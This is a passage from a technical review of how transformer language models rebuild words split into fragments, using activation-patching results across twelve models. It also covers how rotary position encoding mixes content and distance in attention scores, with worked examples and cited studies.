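A head that gives "iens" a high score with "_sap" has only located the first half of the word. The model must also copy useful information from "_sap" and combine it with "iens" to rebuild "sapiens". Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated these steps in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by copying internal vectors between words that share one fragment. Their most detailed results are for Llama2-7B, and they repeated the main measurements on eleven other models, including two of the larger GPT-2 models.

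### Measuring whether a word has come back together

Busigin and Pinter start from words that have their own vocabulary entry, such as "poor". The tokenizer normally turns this word into a single token, but they also give it to the model in two pieces, "_po" and "or". If the model rebuilds the word, its internal vector at "or" should end up close to the vector it computes for the intact token. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of these two vectors in the last layer but one:

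$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{split}},\ h_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

They chose this layer because similarity there is among the best predictors of whether the model continues the two versions the same way. The most likely next token matches the one after the intact word 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

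Whether the model can rebuild a word depends on where the word is split. "_sh|own" has a canonicity of 0.96 and "_show|n" only 0.29, although the second split follows the grammar of the word. After "_show|n", the most likely next token is "ights", as in "nights", and after "_media|n" it is "ation", as in "nation". In both cases, the model treats the final "n" as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter took these examples from the words with the largest gaps between splits, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

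### Two kinds of pairs

Each experiment uses two split words, one with high canonicity and one with low. In the first design, the words share their last fragment, as "po|or" and "err|or" do. The token and position at "or" are the same in both words, so any difference between the two vectors at "or" must come from the first fragment. Only attention can carry information from that fragment to "or".

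In the second design, the words share their first fragment, as "fo|lder" and "fo|od" do. The causal mask prevents the position of "fo" from accessing later tokens, so its vector is the same in both runs at every layer. Attention therefore has the same vector to copy from, and the words differ only in what the model combines with the copied information.

Busigin and Pinter run the word that fails and replace one component's output at the last fragment with the output from the word that succeeds. They then measure how much closer the result comes to the intact form of the successful word:

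$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

All three similarities use the same intact form, for example "poor" when the pair is "po|or" and "err|or". In the first design, the average similarity is 0.44 for the failed split and 0.91 for the successful one. Patching the attention output of layer 1, the second of Llama2-7B's 32 blocks, raises the failed split's average from 0.44 to 0.69, which closes 53 per cent of the gap.

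In the second design, the same patch closes only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closes 52 per cent. So attention delivers information about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with information about the last one. The attention outputs fit this account, with a cosine similarity of 0.948 between two words that share a first fragment and 0.739 between words that don't.

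These patches also change the model's predictions. The table shows how often the most likely next token matches the one after the intact word.

| Condition | Attention patch, shared last fragment | MLP patch, shared first fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, unchanged | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Patched from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Patched from the successful partner | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split, unchanged | 60.4% | 64.0% |

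The starting values are low partly because the failed split is a different word, and even a perfectly rebuilt "error" would not have the same vector as "poor". The 53 per cent therefore measures how much information about the partner's identity passes through one component, not whether the patch has repaired a badly rebuilt "error". The evidence for the MLP's role is also incomplete, because the last fragments differ in the second design, so the patched output carries information about the last fragment alone as well as about the combination.

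### Why the attention pattern seems not to matter

Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 account for 39 per cent of the gap in the first design, and one of them, head 27, accounts for 17 per cent. Head 27's output depends almost entirely on the first fragment. The cosine similarity between its outputs is 0.998 for words that share this fragment and 0.144 for words that don't.

A head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by attention weights, so the difference between "po|or" and "err|or" could come from either factor. Busigin and Pinter patched them separately. The value vectors account for the effect, while patching the queries, the keys or the finished attention pattern changes almost nothing.

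This is a problem for any account of detokenization based on scores, since the six terms involve only queries and keys. The rank of "_sap" in a $T^{ee}$ table would be the same even if the head's value matrix erased everything it read from "_sap". Kamoda and colleagues' formula for the attention layer includes the value vectors, but their split covers only the attention weights that multiply those vectors, and it leaves out the MLP that follows.

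However, a comparison within pairs can't detect an attention pattern that both words share. Suppose a head gives the first fragment a weight of 0.70 in "po|or" and 0.65 in "err|or". Let the value be (1, 0) for "_po" and (0, 1) for "_err", and ignore the other positions:

| Run | Weight on first fragment | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po\|or" | 0.70 | (1, 0) | (0.70, 0) |
| "err\|or" | 0.65 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.65) |
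| "err\|or" with the value from "po\|or" | 0.65 | (1, 0) | (0.65, 0) |
| "err\|or" with the weight from "po\|or" | 0.70 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.70) |

Patching the value almost reproduces the output for "po|or", and patching the attention weight brings it no closer. The value patch still depends on attention, because it would have no effect if the head gave the first fragment no weight in either run.

The same thing happens in other patching experiments. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) traced which heads contribute to GPT-2 small's predictions in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several heads contributed to nearly every prediction, and heads that attend to the previous token were important both in these sentences and in the comparison sentences with three different names. Subtracting one set of results from the other hid the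 generally useful heads.

Busigin and Pinter also give the model just a start marker and the fragments of one word, so a head at "or" can attend to only three positions. In a real text, the same head would have to pick out "_po" among hundreds of tokens, which is the problem the position and token terms address.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of attention more directly by blocking it. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with every word split into single characters. They then compared each model's internal vectors with its input embeddings and measured the share of original tokens that appeared among the five best matches. This share fell in all three models on all four sets of questions when they prevented characters of the same token from attending to each other in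 the first five layers. Accuracy also fell substantially when the blocking started in early layers, and much less when it started later.

Yang and colleagues' block also covers a character's attention to itself, so it removes slightly more than the exchange between characters. The result still shows that attention scores matter, because changing only the scores disrupted the process. It doesn't show whether position or token terms normally direct attention to the right characters.

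### Single-token words and the missing switch

Kamoda and colleagues did not explain how the model switches detokenization off for single-token words. Later experiments have measured the difference between split and single-token words but have not identified its cause.

Busigin and Pinter repeated their first design with pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Phrases have no intact form, so Busigin and Pinter used the unpatched run's own vector as the reference and scored split words the same way for comparison. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for phrases. The layer therefore also passes on information about the previous word in ordinary text, but the effect is about an eighth as large.

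Some attention heads in Llama2-7B seem to specialise in split words. Ferrando and Voita found heads in its lower layers that matter only at later fragments of a word, where they are among the most important heads in their layers. These heads take information from earlier fragments of the same word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them subword joiner heads and describes them as attending exclusively to those earlier fragments.

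The measurement doesn't fully support that description. Ferrando and Voita define a head's role by what each token contributes to its output, which combines the attention weight with the transformed value. A head could always attend to the previous token but copy something influential only when that token is a word fragment. Its contribution would then vary even though its attention pattern stayed the same.

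In Llama2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues found more early-layer attention within split words than from intact words to their predecessors, which suggests that at least part of the switch is in the scores. The rest could be in the values or in the MLP, which might combine two tokens only when they form a pair it has learned. A switch in the MLP would not appear in $T^{ee}$ or any other part of a score.

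The leading space is one possible cue to whether a token continues a word. In GPT-2, "iens" has no leading space, which usually means it continues a word, whereas "_cat" starts one. The current token's embedding contains this information, so a first-layer head could use it. Comparing the $T^{ee}$ values and positional kernels of the two kinds of tokens would show whether any head does. But the cue can't be enough on its own, because the "n" in "_show|n" has no leading space either, and Llama2-7B still treats it as the start of another word.

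### Relays in longer words

Words split into more fragments take more layers to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter measure this by patching the whole residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recording the first layer where the patch closes 80 per cent of the gap. In Llama2-7B, that is layer 2 for words in two fragments and layer 6 for words in six. The third fragment adds about three layers, and each further one adds less than one.

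The layer at which the model reaches the threshold also depends on how far the differing fragment is from the end of the word. For two three-fragment words, the model reaches it at layer 5 when only the first fragment differs and at layer 3 when only the middle one does.

One explanation is that the middle fragments pass information along. In the pair "_ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "_part|ic|ipa|tion", the tokens "ic" and "ipa" are the same, so their vectors can differ only through information from "_ant" or "_part". Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the successful word and replaced the vector at a middle fragment with the one from the failed word. Canonicity at the last fragment fell, so the model had been using information about the first fragment stored at the middle one.

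Each middle fragment contributes during a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position. In five-fragment words, corrupting all the middle positions together lowers canonicity by up to 21 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in three-fragment words. The joint effect in five-fragment words is 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position separately, which suggests that the middle positions partly compensate for each other when only one is corrupted.

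Mehta and colleagues left open whether a model builds "Layla" from "Lay" or collects "L" and "ay" separately. The relay experiment, on a different model, helps answer this by showing that later fragments use what earlier ones have gathered. Direct attention to the first fragment may also contribute, since much of the canonicity survives when all the relays are corrupted in one layer.

As with the prefix "Lay", the first-layer $T^{ee}$ table has no entry for such a relay, which can work only from the second layer on.

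### Depth and position encoding

Attention and the feed-forward layers play the same roles in all twelve models, but the number of layers involved varies. The table gives the share of the gap closed by patching the residual stream after layer 1, and the first layer where the patch closes at least 80 per cent of the gap. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 7 is the eighth block.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Gap closed at layer 1, two fragments | 80% layer, two fragments | 80% layer, four fragments |
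|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 83% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 52% | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | rotary | 32 | 61% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 74% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 60% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 62% | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 4% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 2% | 7 | 15 |
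| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 2% | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 26% | 7 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 16% | 10 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the depth as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute position embeddings. No other property they compared, including width, depth, parameter count, tokenizer and training data, separates the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the most informative comparison because they share a tokenizer, a training collection and an MLP activation function, though GPT-J has more than four times as many parameters. Layer 1 closes 83 per cent of the gap in GPT-J and 4 per cent in GPT-Neo.

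The twelve models amount to fewer than twelve independent cases because some belong to the same family. The five with learned embeddings come from three families and the six with rotary encoding come from four, so an unlisted design choice that also differs between these two groups could also explain the split.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can single out the previous token in one step. A model with learned embeddings would first have to work out relative position from two absolute positions, which takes several layers. They say this account fits all twelve models but that they have not tested it.

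The suggestion fits GPT-2 small, whose very precise previous-token head is in the fifth layer and relies on the output of earlier ones.

But the test inputs are a poor match for the explanation. A head that spread its attention evenly over a start marker and two fragments would still give the first fragment a third of it. Failing to single out the previous token matters far more at position 500 than at position 2, so something else may slow these models down. For example, the start marker might receive most of the attention. Repeating the experiment with words in the middle of long texts, and forcing early heads in GPT-2 to attend to the previous token, would test the explanation properly.

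Some evidence suggests that the short inputs are representative. Busigin and Pinter averaged the vectors of successful splits and of failed ones, at the layer where 80 per cent of the gap closes, and used the direction between the two averages as a classifier. In Llama2-7B, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, and with an AUROC of 0.91 for other words inside Wikipedia sentences. They removed the middle 60 per cent of cases, which makes the task easier, but the transfer suggests that the early layers represent success in much the same way in both settings.

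Models with rotary encoding don't all rebuild words in their early layers, at least by the measure Yang and colleagues use. They tested three such models on words split into single characters. Gemma-2-9B-It recovers most tokens in its early layers, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovers only about a quarter there and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. But the measure counts a token as recovered only when a vector resembles the token's input embedding, and a model can use information about a word before its vector takes that form.

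### How much the first layer of GPT-2 can explain

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization also happens after the first layer, but suggest that in a model with only 12 layers, one layer may capture the main mechanism. Results from larger GPT-2 models count against this. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, copying the entire residual stream at the last fragment after two blocks closes just 2.3 per cent of the gap. Even in Llama2-7B, where the process is fast, the second block is the decisive one, and its input already contains the first block's output.

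GPT-2's first layer may still contribute despite its low figure. The patch changes only the last fragment's position, so heads in later layers still read from the wrong first fragment and may overwrite what the patch added. In the models with learned embeddings, the first fragment's position remains essential until somewhere between layers 5 and 8. First-layer attention could therefore begin a process that later layers repeat and complete.

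Busigin and Pinter did not test GPT-2 small. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL both reach the threshold at layer 7, although one has 36 layers and the other 48, which suggests that the layer at which this happens does not simply scale with model size. If GPT-2 small also reached it at layer 7, rebuilding a word would take up more than half of its 12 layers, whereas if it needed the same fifth of the network as GPT-2 Large, it would finish at about layer 2.

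The choice of words is the strongest reason to think the experiments understate the first layer's contribution. Measuring canonicity requires an intact token for comparison, so the experiments use only words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. GPT-2 would hardly ever have received "_po" followed by "or" in training, because the tokenizer merges them into "_poor", so training would have done little to raise $T^{ee}$ for that pair. "_sap" and "iens" do occur together in training, and head 7 has learned to give that pair a high score. GPT-2 might therefore rebuild "sapiens" in fewer layers than it needs for an artificially split word.

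This restriction means that the depths in the table may not apply to the words for which detokenization matters most. Busigin and Pinter recognise this and say that studying such words would require another reference or a test of the model's behaviour. The restriction can't explain why models with rotary encoding are faster, since they received artificial splits too.

Their comparison of ordinary phrases offers part of a solution. It uses the unpatched run's own vector as the reference, so it would also work for a natural pair such as "_sap|iens" and "Al|iens". Patching the first-layer attention output of GPT-2 small from one word to the other would show how much of the difference between them passes through that layer, but not whether the model has rebuilt either word correctly. Repeating this for many pairs would also show whether a high $T^{ee}$ between two fragments predicts a large patching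 effect.

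## Splitting the score in models with rotary position encoding

Most current language models lack the position table needed to compute $T^{pp}$ and $T^{p}$. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. The parameters of such a model still determine the first-layer score of any two tokens at any distance. But position multiplies content in that score, whereas GPT-2 adds position to content before computing the score.

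### Why the six terms disappear

In the first layer of a rotary model, the input vector is the token embedding alone, so the query and the key have no position part. The head adds position after computing them, by rotation. A head of width 64 groups the query's coordinates into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle $\omega i$, where $i$ is the query's position and each plane has its own rate $\omega$. It rotates the key in the same planes by $\omega j$, where $j$ is the key's position.

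Take one plane, with query $(q_1, q_2)$ and key $(k_1, k_2)$ before rotation, and let $d = i - j$ be the distance between the tokens. The plane contributes

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos\omega d + (q_1k_2-q_2k_1)\sin\omega d = |q|\,|k|\cos(\omega d-\varphi)$$

to the score, where $\varphi$ is the angle from the unrotated query to the unrotated key. The full score is the sum of these waves over all planes.

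GPT-2's $T^{pp}$ can contain a wave of the same form, but the trained matrix fixes its height and phase, so the wave is the same for all tokens. In a rotary model, the height depends on the lengths of the query and key, and the phase depends on their directions, so the two tokens determine both height and phase. The wave for "iens" and "_sap" may peak one position back, while the wave for another pair peaks five positions back. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe "what" and "where" as entangled in rotary encoding.

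*On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) makes the difference precise by grouping the parts of a score according to how many of the two input vectors they involve. The table applies this to the first layer, leaving out layer normalisation, as O'Desky does, and assuming that only GPT-2 has biases.

| Part of the score depends on | GPT-2 | ALiBi | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | $T^{ee}$, one matrix for all distances | one matrix for all distances | a different matrix for each distance |
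| One token | $T^{ep}$, $T^{pe}$, $T^{e}$ | nothing | nothing |
| Position alone | $T^{pp}$, $T^{p}$ | the distance penalty | nothing |

Setting both token embeddings to zero leaves the positional terms in GPT-2's attention score and the penalty in ALiBi's. In a rotary model without biases, the score becomes zero at every distance.

A positional kernel also means something different in a rotary model. If the context is filled with copies of a single token, the attention pattern in ALiBi is the same whichever token is used, and this is nearly true in GPT-2. In a rotary model the pattern depends on the token, because each token has its own heights and phases.

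However, these models avoid two of the difficulties with GPT-2. The divisor $\sigma$ depends only on the token, because normalisation comes before the rotation that encodes position. There is also no position table, so a constant vector $c$ cannot be moved between it and the token embeddings.

### A static part and a positional part

Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the normalised input vectors, and let $R(d)$ be the matrix that rotates every plane by its own angle $\omega d$. The score is then

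$$s_{i,j} = x_i\,G(d)\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad G(d) = W^Q R(d) W^{K\top}$$

The matrices $G(d)$ do not depend on which coordinates training produced for the queries and keys. In GPT-2, any invertible change of coordinates in a head's queries leaves the scores unchanged if the keys undergo the matching change, so a single coordinate has no meaning. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, points out that rotary encoding leaves much less freedom. Only rotations and rescalings within each plane keep the scores the same at every distance. It therefore makes sense to ask what a head's fast or slow planes do.

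Bento splits the matrix into two parts:

$$G(d) = G(0) + P(d), \qquad P(d) = W^Q\,[R(d)-I]\,W^{K\top}$$

The static part $G(0)$ is the query–key matrix without rotation, which gives the score two tokens would have at distance zero. The positional part $P(d)$ is the change from that score when the tokens are $d$ positions apart.

$P(d)$ does not correspond to $T^{pp}$, because the score still multiplies it by a token vector on each side, so the effect of distance can depend on the tokens. For example, moving "_sap" from one position before "iens" to four positions before it may raise its score with "iens", while the same move lowers the score of "Al".

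Distance zero is also only one possible reference. Under the causal mask, a token can attend only to itself at that distance, so the static score of "iens" with "_sap" describes a situation that never occurs. For joining split words, $G(1)$ would be a more natural reference.

The choice of reference distance can reverse the apparent meaning of the static part without changing the total score. Suppose the score for a pair of tokens is a single wave, $\cos d$, where $d is the distance between them. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. With distance 0 as the reference, the static part is 1 and seems to raise the pair's score, and the positional part at distance 1 is −0.46. With distance 3 as the reference, the static part is −0.99 and seems to lower the score, and the positional part at distance 1 is 1.53.

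### A measure of how much distance can matter

Bento's measure $\rho$ compares the sizes of the two parts. The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each head,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{\|P(d)\|^2}{\|G(0)\|^2}, \qquad D=\{1,2,4,8,\dots\}$$

where the distances double until they reach the model's context length. Doubling them gives the fast and the slow planes similar coverage, because the rates of rotation are also spaced by a constant factor. A head with $\rho=0$ gives the same score at every distance in $D$, whatever the input.

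A head with one plane shows what $\rho$ responds to. Each of the two query coordinates is the dot product of the input with a trained weight vector. Suppose these two vectors are perpendicular and both have length $a$. Multiplying by $W^Q$ then only scales sizes by $a$, so

$$\|G(0)\|^2 = a^2\,\|W^{K\top}\|^2, \qquad \|P(d)\|^2 = a^2\,\|[R(d)-I]\,W^{K\top}\|^2$$

The matrix $R(d)-I$ takes a vector to the difference between its rotated and its original version. By the law of cosines, the squared length of that difference is $2-2\cos\omega d$ times the squared length of the original, so

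$$\frac{\|P(d)\|^2}{\|G(0)\|^2} = 2-2\cos\omega d$$

For a fast plane with $\omega=1$, this is 0.92, 2.83 and 3.31 at distances 1, 2 and 4. For a slow plane with $\omega=1/10{,}000$, it is practically zero at these distances and only 0.04 at distance 2,048. If a head has many planes and all its query weight vectors are perpendicular, $\rho$ is an average over the planes, weighted by how much each contributes to the static part. A low $\rho$ then means the head relies mainly on slow planes. Real weight vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so planes can also reinforce or cancel each other.

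Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head. After a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head attends to the B that followed the first A, which helps the model predict B again. The repetition can be at any distance, so such a head should depend little on distance. Bento measured this behaviour on repeated random sequences in four rotary models without biases:

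| Model | Spearman correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are substantial for a number computed from the parameters alone. Bento interprets $\rho$ as a head's capacity to use position rather than its actual use of position. The Frobenius norm weights every direction of the input space equally, but real input vectors lie more in some directions than others, and a large entry in $P(d)$ has no effect if the input components it multiplies are always zero.

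The measure also depends on parts of the score that the softmax cancels. If part of $G(0)$ adds the same amount to the score of every context token, it increases the denominator of $\rho$ without changing any attention weight. Bento expects such parts to stay small because weight decay pushes unneeded parameters towards zero during training.

The work is an extended abstract for a workshop and reports no test on previous-token heads, which would be the natural counterpart to induction heads and matter more for detokenization. If $\rho$ measures what Bento proposes, previous-token heads should have unusually high $\rho$.

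Bento also tried a practical use. YaRN is a method that changes the rotation rates so that a model can process longer texts than it did in training. Bento applied it to Mistral-7B, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest $\rho$, and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Heads changed | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
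| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with the highest $\rho$ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing fewer heads would probably do less damage regardless of which ones were chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half of the heads. Both lengths are also within the range the model already handles, so the trial does not test whether the selective version helps with longer texts.

### Fast planes for position, slow planes for content

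*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) studies how a trained model uses its planes. Its main example is Gemma 7B, which has 128 planes per head. In standard rotary encoding, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

A plane can contribute at most the product of its query and key lengths to the score. Barbero and colleagues therefore ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged these lengths in each layer. The slowest planes had by far the longest queries and keys. The model noticeably used the fast planes mainly in the first and last layers, and within the first layer, mainly in two of the 16 heads.

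Those two are positional heads, which attend to a fixed relative position almost regardless of the tokens. Barbero and colleagues show a head in Gemma's first layer that attends to the previous token, and explain how rotation makes this possible. Suppose that in a fast plane all keys are the same, and every query equals that key turned back by one step. The score is then proportional to $\cos\omega(d-1)$, which peaks at $d=1$, the previous token.

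With $\omega=1$ and a height of 10, the score falls by 4.6 points from the previous token to either of its neighbours. The slow waves in GPT-2's position table barely change over one step. A long enough query or key makes the peak as sharp as needed.

One plane is not enough to single out the previous position in a long text. The wave $\cos(d-1)$ returns to 0.9998 at distance 45, so a head using only this plane would attend to that position almost as much as to the previous one. Gemma's second-fastest plane turns by 0.93 radians per position, and its wave is close to its minimum at distance 45, so using both planes removes the false peak.

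A previous-token head in the first layer also fits Busigin and Pinter's explanation of why rotary models rebuild words early.

The uneven use of layers could also explain part of Bento's correlations. An induction head needs information that an earlier layer has copied from each token to its successor, so it cannot be in the first layer. If first-layer heads also tend to have a high $\rho$, the two measures would correlate somewhat even if $\rho$ were unrelated to induction among heads in the same layer. Computing the correlations separately for each layer would show whether they also hold within layers.

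Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow planes carry meaning, since a match between two tokens lasts over long distances there. But even a plane that rotates at 1/10,000 radians per position makes a quarter turn after about 15,700 positions, and at that distance a query and key that matched perfectly contribute nothing to the score. Llama 3's slowest rate is about 1/500,000, which moves this point to about 785,000 positions. Barbero and colleagues removed the rotation from the slowest planes altogether and report that this improved models with 2 billion parameters.

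Later work supports the division between fast and slow planes. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, found that how positional a head's behaviour is in rotary language models corresponds closely to which frequencies it uses. The study also found that performance on tasks requiring only position or only token identity depended on which frequencies the heads could access. This second result is stronger evidence than the lengths of queries and keys because it comes from changing the model. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the idea to heads that retrieve related tokens from far back, using only their slow planes to select candidate tokens with little compute.

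*AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that many heads leave most of their planes nearly unused. In a one-layer model trained on artificial data, heads that had to attend further back used planes that rotate more slowly. *AdaRoPE* therefore argues for letting each head learn its own rotation rates.

Barbero and colleagues also dispute the common view that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance. The original argument for this view assumed identical, constant queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. These results count against Kamoda and colleagues' suggestion that a preference for nearby tokens might be built into rotary encoding, as it is into ALiBi. A rotary model can learn such a preference, but the rotation does not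 impose it. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, likewise conclude from a theoretical model of recommendation systems that relative position encodings can shift weight towards either older or newer items.

### Preferences that change with distance

In GPT-2's first layer, for a given current token, the attention weight is approximately a positional kernel times a content factor. If "_sap" has twice the content factor of "Al", it gets twice the attention "Al" would get at any given position. Gibson warns that this factorization can fail in rotary models. A head might prefer one token at even positions and another at odd ones, or act as a repeated-token head at some positions and an induction head at others.

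A single fast plane is enough to produce this effect. In the invented example below, the current token is "iens", and the wave peaks at distance 1 for "_sap" and at distance 4 for "Al":

| Distance | Score of "_sap": $10\cos(d-1)$ | Score of "Al": $10\cos(d-4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static part) | 5.4 | −6.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | −9.9 |
| 4 | −9.9 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 9.6 | −9.9 |

The static part ranks "_sap" above "Al", which is correct at distances 1 and 7 but wrong at distance 4, so no single table of token pairs can describe this head.

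Gibson raised the problem after a preliminary look at Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, but could not tell whether it occurs there. A steady alternation between even and odd positions is unlikely with the standard rates, because even the fastest plane needs more than six positions for a full turn, but preferences could still change more slowly. Heads that rely on slow planes should show little of this change over short distances, so computing $\rho$ first would help find heads that one table can summarize reasonably well.

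For detokenization the problem is less serious, because the two fragments of a word are always next to each other. In the first layer of a bias-free rotary model, the table

$$e_i\,G(1)\,e_j^{\top}/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$$

gives the exact score of every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. It is more directly relevant than GPT-2's $T^{ee}$, which leaves out the mixed terms and depends on $c$. Comparing it with the tables for $G(2)$, $G(3)$ and so on would show whether a head favours a fragment more when it comes directly before the current token. The bigram test could then run on the table for $G(1)$, with the same correction for common tokens that GPT-2's table needs.

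### What a key bias adds

A key bias has no effect in GPT-2 because its product with the query is the same for every context position. In a rotary model, the head adds the bias before rotating the key, so the bias turns with the position of the context token. With a bias in both the query and the key, the score has four terms:

$$s_{i,j} = x_iG(d)x_j^{\top} + x_iW^QR(d)\,b^{K\top} + b^QR(d)W^{K\top}x_j^{\top} + b^QR(d)\,b^{K\top}$$

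The term with both biases contains no token vector. It is a sum of waves whose heights and phases depend only on the parameters, so it can favour the previous token, for example, whatever the text is. The second term lets the current token influence which distances the head favours, as $T^{ep}$ does with absolute positions in GPT-2. The third term lets the context token influence this too.

A term that pairs a token with a position can have a large effect. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small image models to tell which of two objects is on the left. These models add position embeddings as GPT-2 does. In one head, the counterpart of $T^{ep}$ rose steadily from left to right, so the object on the right got more attention. Removing its contribution reduced left–right accuracy to near chance. The current token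 in these models is always the same special symbol, so the term works as a fixed preference for certain positions, much as $T^{p}$ does in GPT-2.

Bias-free models can obtain a similar term from whatever their input vectors have in common. Let $m$ be the average of the normalised input vectors, and write each vector as $m + u$. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{i,j} = m\,G(d)\,m^{\top} + u_i\,G(d)\,m^{\top} + m\,G(d)\,u_j^{\top} + u_i\,G(d)\,u_j^{\top}$$

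The first term again depends only on distance. This would let a bias-free model such as Gemma 7B produce nearly identical keys in a fast plane. As with centring in GPT-2, the terms depend on the choice of average, and the last term still mixes content with distance.

*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which some internal vectors have a few extremely large coordinates. The paper argues that after normalisation these act as fixed biases that support an attention sink. Rotation makes their contribution to the score a sum of cosines that vary with the distance between query and key. A sink must attract attention from everywhere in the text, so this sum must stay large at every distance. Slowly rotating planes can keep it large, but a fast plane's contribution would change sign every few positions.

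### Heads that rotate only some coordinates

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. Pythia models rotate a quarter of the coordinates, for efficiency. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score of such a head as a sum over the rotated pairs plus a sum over the remaining coordinates:

$$s_{i,j} = q_i^{\mathrm{rot}}R(d)\,k_j^{\mathrm{rot}\top} + q_i^{\mathrm{un}}\,k_j^{\mathrm{un}\top}$$

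This split is exact and needs no reference distance. The unrotated part depends on distance only through the input vectors. The rotated part still combines content with distance, so the split does not completely separate content from position. A key bias cancels in the unrotated coordinates, as in GPT-2, but remains in the rotated ones.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applies this split to a head in Pythia-1B that helps the model close nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The head is in the fifteenth of 16 layers and has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates.

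Ji and colleagues recomputed its attention on 256 strings of brackets from each part of the score separately, and counted how often the highest attention weight fell on the matching bracket:

| Part of the score | Highest attention on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 17.57% |
| Unrotated coordinates only | 15.27% |
| Rotated coordinates only | 0.041% |

Most of the head's ability to find the bracket therefore comes from the unrotated coordinates. The rotated coordinates alone do much worse than chance, which is at least 1.25 per cent with at most 80 positions, so they must give higher scores to other positions. Yet including them raises the success rate from 15.27 to 17.57 per cent, perhaps because they lower the scores of some wrong candidates. As in GPT-2, a term's effect on attention depends on the other terms in the score.

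In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching bracket with one from another string that had a different type of opening bracket at the same position. This changed the key's content but not its rotation angle. Average attention to the matching bracket fell by 65.5 per cent, from 0.183 to 0.063.

"Content" has a broad meaning here because the input vectors already contain the results of 14 layers, including information about how deeply the brackets are nested and possibly about position. The unrotated part therefore depends on more than the token, unlike $T^{ee}$ in GPT-2's first layer, which depends on the token alone apart from the divisor. The head also finds the right bracket in fewer than one case in five, so the result describes a component that does only part of the bracket matching.

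### Designs that separate content from position

Transformer-XL, TUPE and DeBERTa had split the score by design before rotary encoding became common. Some newer designs are meant to keep the advantages of rotation while preventing content from influencing the preferred distance.

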